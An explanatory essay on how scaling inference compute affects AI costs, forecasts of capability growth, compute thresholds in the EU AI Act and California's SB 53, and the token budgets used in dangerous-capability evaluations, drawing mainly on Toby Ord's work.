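Replacing two orders of magnitude of pretraining compute takes 2 ÷ 0.7, or about 2.9, orders of magnitude of inference compute, roughly 700 times as much per answer. If an answer normally costs 10 cents, the ability arrives almost three years early but costs about $70 each time. This works only if the model keeps improving over the whole 700-fold range, and many models level off sooner.

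Extrapolation can also overestimate how fast AI will progress. On the MATH problems that Ord analysed, the reasoning model's chains of thought had up to 30 times as many tokens as the base model's answers. A company can afford one such increase, but the table shows what happens if it repeats the increase every year, starting from a 1,000-token answer at $10 per million tokens.

| Year | Tokens per answer | Cost at a constant token price | Cost if the token price falls tenfold a year |
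|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| 1 | 30,000 | $0.30 | $0.03 |
| 2 | 900,000 | $9 | $0.09 |
| 3 | 27 million | $270 | $0.27 |

A trend line fitted to the years when answers grew 30-fold in length assumes that they will keep growing at that rate. Falling prices could keep the cost manageable for a while, but at 50 tokens a second the last answer in that projection would take more than six days to generate.

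### If customers use the extra compute

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, February 2025, revised October 2025) distinguishes the inference that companies use to answer customers from the inference they use internally to train better models, because the two have very different consequences.

Suppose most of the extra inference compute is used to serve customers. When a company finishes training a model, it can run the model on the same chips, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated that they could run millions of copies. If each copy needs 100 times as much inference compute, the company can run only a hundredth as many, so the new model does 1 per cent as much work when it comes out.

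The first systems to match human workers would also cost more. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Ord considered a model at "GPT-6 level", by which he meant 10,000 times GPT-4's compute. A developer who reached that level through inference would pay about 10,000 times as much for every task, so a system that might have cost $1 an hour could cost $10,000 an hour. The rule of thumb gives a similar figure. Replacing four orders of magnitude of pretraining takes 5.7 orders of magnitude of inference, but a model with 10,000 times the pretraining would be about 100 times larger and so cost more to run, which leaves a net difference in running cost of about 5,000-fold.

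If human-level AI cost $1 an hour to run, companies would switch to it immediately and could use the profits to buy more chips. At $10,000 an hour, few would use it, and governments and safety researchers could study it before it had much effect on society. If the cost then fell 5- to 10-fold a year, it would take two to three years to reach $120 an hour, the cost of the human engineer in the last section. This delay would occur only if developers reached human level mainly by using more compute relative to what a person would cost. Redwood Research's Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 came in other ways.

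High running costs would also make a model's weights less valuable to a thief, who would still have to pay for the inference. Open-weight models would be less useful, and Ord thinks they would be somewhat less of a risk. But a person who wants help with a chemical or biological weapon may need only a few answers and can afford a lot of inference for each, which would make more models capable enough to help. Ord mentions this exception briefly, but it seems more important for safety than the general rule, because the worst misuse may not require running a model at scale.

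Training works best with all the chips in one place, whereas a company can answer customers from many smaller data centres. A shift towards inference would therefore make it easier to find enough electricity, but harder for governments to spot new frontier models by watching the largest sites. Ord expects that export controls on chips and rules that make cloud providers identify their customers will also become less effective.

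### If developers use it in training

A company can also use long reasoning to write training data for its next model. Ord thinks a shortage of good text may be holding back pretraining. The internet has about 30 times as much text as OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-4, yet court documents show that Meta turned to LibGen, a collection of pirated books, because it could not match GPT-4 without those books. A model that thinks for longer can write better proofs and programs, and a checker can discard the ones that fail. The model can also edit essays over several rounds or filter poor documents out of existing data. If this works, companies can go back to scaling pretraining, and forecasts based on training compute become more useful again.

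Expert iteration, in which each new model learns to give directly the answers that the last one reached through long reasoning, would have a larger effect. Customers would not have to pay for the extra thinking, and each round might take much less time than the gap between big pretraining runs. Ord says this could bring forward artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). In the same month, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord wrote that relying on inference at deployment "lengthens timelines". A forecaster who knows only that inference is growing can't tell which effect will be larger.

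There is little public evidence that companies have made this loop work. Ord says its absence so far "should give pause". Ruiloba Portilla argued in August 2026 that the conditions for it are in place, because models are getting smaller for their training compute and the cost of running the Intelligence Index at a given score is falling about 73-fold a year. The 73-fold figure is the median across several score levels, and weighted averages give 27-fold or 32,000-fold, depending on whether he leaves out one outlier. A company would also build smaller, cheaper models simply to serve customers, so the trend is weak evidence that any company is running the loop.

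Outsiders might not notice if a company developed a much better model and kept it internal. Scores on public benchmarks could rise slowly, then jump when the company released the model. Under the EU AI Act, inference during training counts as training compute, but the duties for powerful models begin only when a company puts the model on the EU market. Ord therefore wants companies to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them.

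### What forecasters expect

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum in February 2026, Ord estimated that adding compute would become roughly half as important to AI progress as it had been since 2020. He expected a little slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He thought companies could still increase reinforcement learning about tenfold before it used as much compute as pretraining, which was more room than he had seen the previous October, and perhaps tenfold again after that. His forecast is based on the assumption that nobody finds a new way to turn compute into ability, though he accepts that someone may.

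Ord's view will be hard to test. He said he wouldn't be surprised if METR's time horizons kept rising, partly because agents were spending more on inference, so longer horizons would not necessarily count against his view. He also thinks reinforcement learning mostly improves abilities that are easy to check, which makes benchmarks a worse guide to other abilities.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, shows no slowing so far. The top score rose about 14 points a year between September 2024 and September 2026. In data up to December 2025, it grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. The first reasoning models arrived during the faster period, so longer thinking may explain part of the change. The index doesn't include the compute used to reach each score, so it can't show how large that part is.

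In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (November 2025) modelled METR's time horizon as a function of training compute and algorithms. They assumed that better algorithms depend on investment in compute, which rules out AI rapidly improving its own software without more hardware. Since horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they concluded that the growth of one must be proportional to the growth of the other. If the growth rate of compute halved, a horizon that had been doubling every four months would double every eight. Inference is not a separate input in this model. If agents' horizons grew partly because their runs got longer, the model treats that growth as an effect of training compute or algorithms, and its forecasts would be too high once runs stopped getting longer.

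Other forecasters extend METR's trend directly, and their results depend heavily on the doubling time they use. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) measured 14 models on a larger set of tasks in January and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about seven months since 2019. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put it at 4 to 4.5 months in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a month of work, or about 167 hours, takes 3.4 doublings. That would take 10 months if the horizon doubles every 89 days, 14 months if it doubles every four months, and two years if it doubles every seven months.

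These dates mark when an agent could succeed at the work half the time, at whatever cost METR allowed. They are also becoming harder to check because even the larger set of tasks is nearly saturated, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*.

It is unclear how much a model's time horizon depends on its token budget. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that raising the budget fourfold, to 32 million tokens, barely changed GPT-5's preliminary horizon. AISI's estimate for cyber tasks, however, was seven times longer with 20 times as many tokens. If horizons double every four months, that difference equals 11 months of progress. The tasks and the range of budgets were different, but the age of the model may matter too. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and AISI found that larger budgets rarely helped until late that year. Forecasters who compare models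 at different budgets may therefore mistake the effect of a larger budget for an improvement in the model.

Capping spending tests Ord's view more directly. One analysis of METR's public data counted only successes that cost less than a set fraction of a human's pay. Even with the cap at one thirty-second of human cost, the horizon doubled about every three months. This is good evidence that recent growth in horizons did not depend on agents becoming more expensive relative to humans, though the analysis relies on estimated token prices and on tasks that may suit AI unusually well.

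METR has since proposed a measure that includes cost, the "expenditure horizon." The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* defines it as the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. At smaller budgets, the AI achieves more for the same money. Early results on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly, were underwhelming, but newer models may do better.

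### Training-compute thresholds in law

Regulators use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny, because it is easy to measure and roughly predicts ability. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) explains that Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must evaluate such a model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. About 20 models appeared to be above this threshold at the end of 2024. The European Commission can change the threshold as technology develops. California's SB 53 combines a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a revenue test, and a US executive order, since rescinded, also used 10²⁶.

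None of these thresholds counts the inference compute that customers use. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that uses 10,000 times more inference. By his rule of thumb, it would perform like a model trained with almost 10²⁷ operations (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference poster by Caparelli Piochi, gives the real example of DeepSeek's R1, which was trained with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the EU line, and matched the scores OpenAI reported for o1.

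In February 2025, Ord wrote that inference scaling threatened to "break" the whole approach. By October he said only that it complicates matters, since models with more training compute can also use more inference and are still likely to be the most capable. Ruiloba Portilla's results from August 2026 support his later, milder view. Models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget, and the top scores needed large amounts of both training and inference compute.

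Ruiloba Portilla and Ord hardly disagree about the exchange rate. If 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute can replace one of training compute, each order of inference is worth 1 ÷ 1.4, or 0.71, orders of training. They disagree about how far this rate holds. Ruiloba Portilla measured one order of magnitude, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ operations, while Ord's example needs almost three, and scores in the data level off before then. But the data leave out repeated sampling with a filter, which should work best on tasks a program can check, such as breaking into computers. Ruiloba Portilla is open about how thin the data are, but he wrote the study during a fellowship at the institute whose proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations.

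Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to count inference compute as well as training compute. Simply adding the two would change the total very little, because an agent that runs R1 for 100 million tokens uses about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations, or two-millionths of what DeepSeek used to train it. Regulators would instead have to convert inference into the training compute it replaces. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that 100 to 1,000 times more inference cuts the training compute needed by a factor of about 100, and that in mathematics and programming, 100,000 to a million times more cuts it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. These rates vary by task, and the amount of inference depends on the user, so the same model could fall above or below a regulatory threshold. Forethought objects that such a rule would regulate how people use a model instead of the model itself.

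Ord suggests keeping a limit of 10²⁶ operations and adding a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models that have had extra training to reason at length. This is easier to apply, though it makes a simple threshold less clear and would cover many more companies. Regulators could also decide which models to cover by testing what they can do. Ord notes that Article 51 of the EU's law already lets officials designate a model based on its capabilities, whereas California's law does not.

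### Safety tests on a small budget

The result of a capability test can depend on its token budget. No model finished AISI's simulated attack on a company network with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have reported that none could do it.

Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set and run dangerous-capability tests at that budget and at smaller ones. Developers would also keep full records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses and show them to auditors on request. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to take inference compute into account. The records are the weakest part of the proposal, because a model's written reasoning doesn't fully explain how it reaches its answer. The proposal also doesn't cover small models that gain ability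 without extra inference by learning from a larger model's answers.

A declared maximum for each request may not be enough for agents, which can make hundreds of requests on one job. Evaluators could instead test agents at several total budgets and check whether the success rate is still rising at the largest budget. If it is, the result is only a lower limit on what the model can do.

Evaluators also need a larger compute budget over time, because attackers can afford more compute as inference gets cheaper. If the cost of inference falls 5- to 10-fold a year, an attacker will be able to afford ten times as much compute as today within 12 to 17 months, so a test run with that much compute now will no longer exceed what attackers can use. A company that runs the model on its own servers can then test it again and add restrictions, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot restrict copies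 that people have already downloaded.
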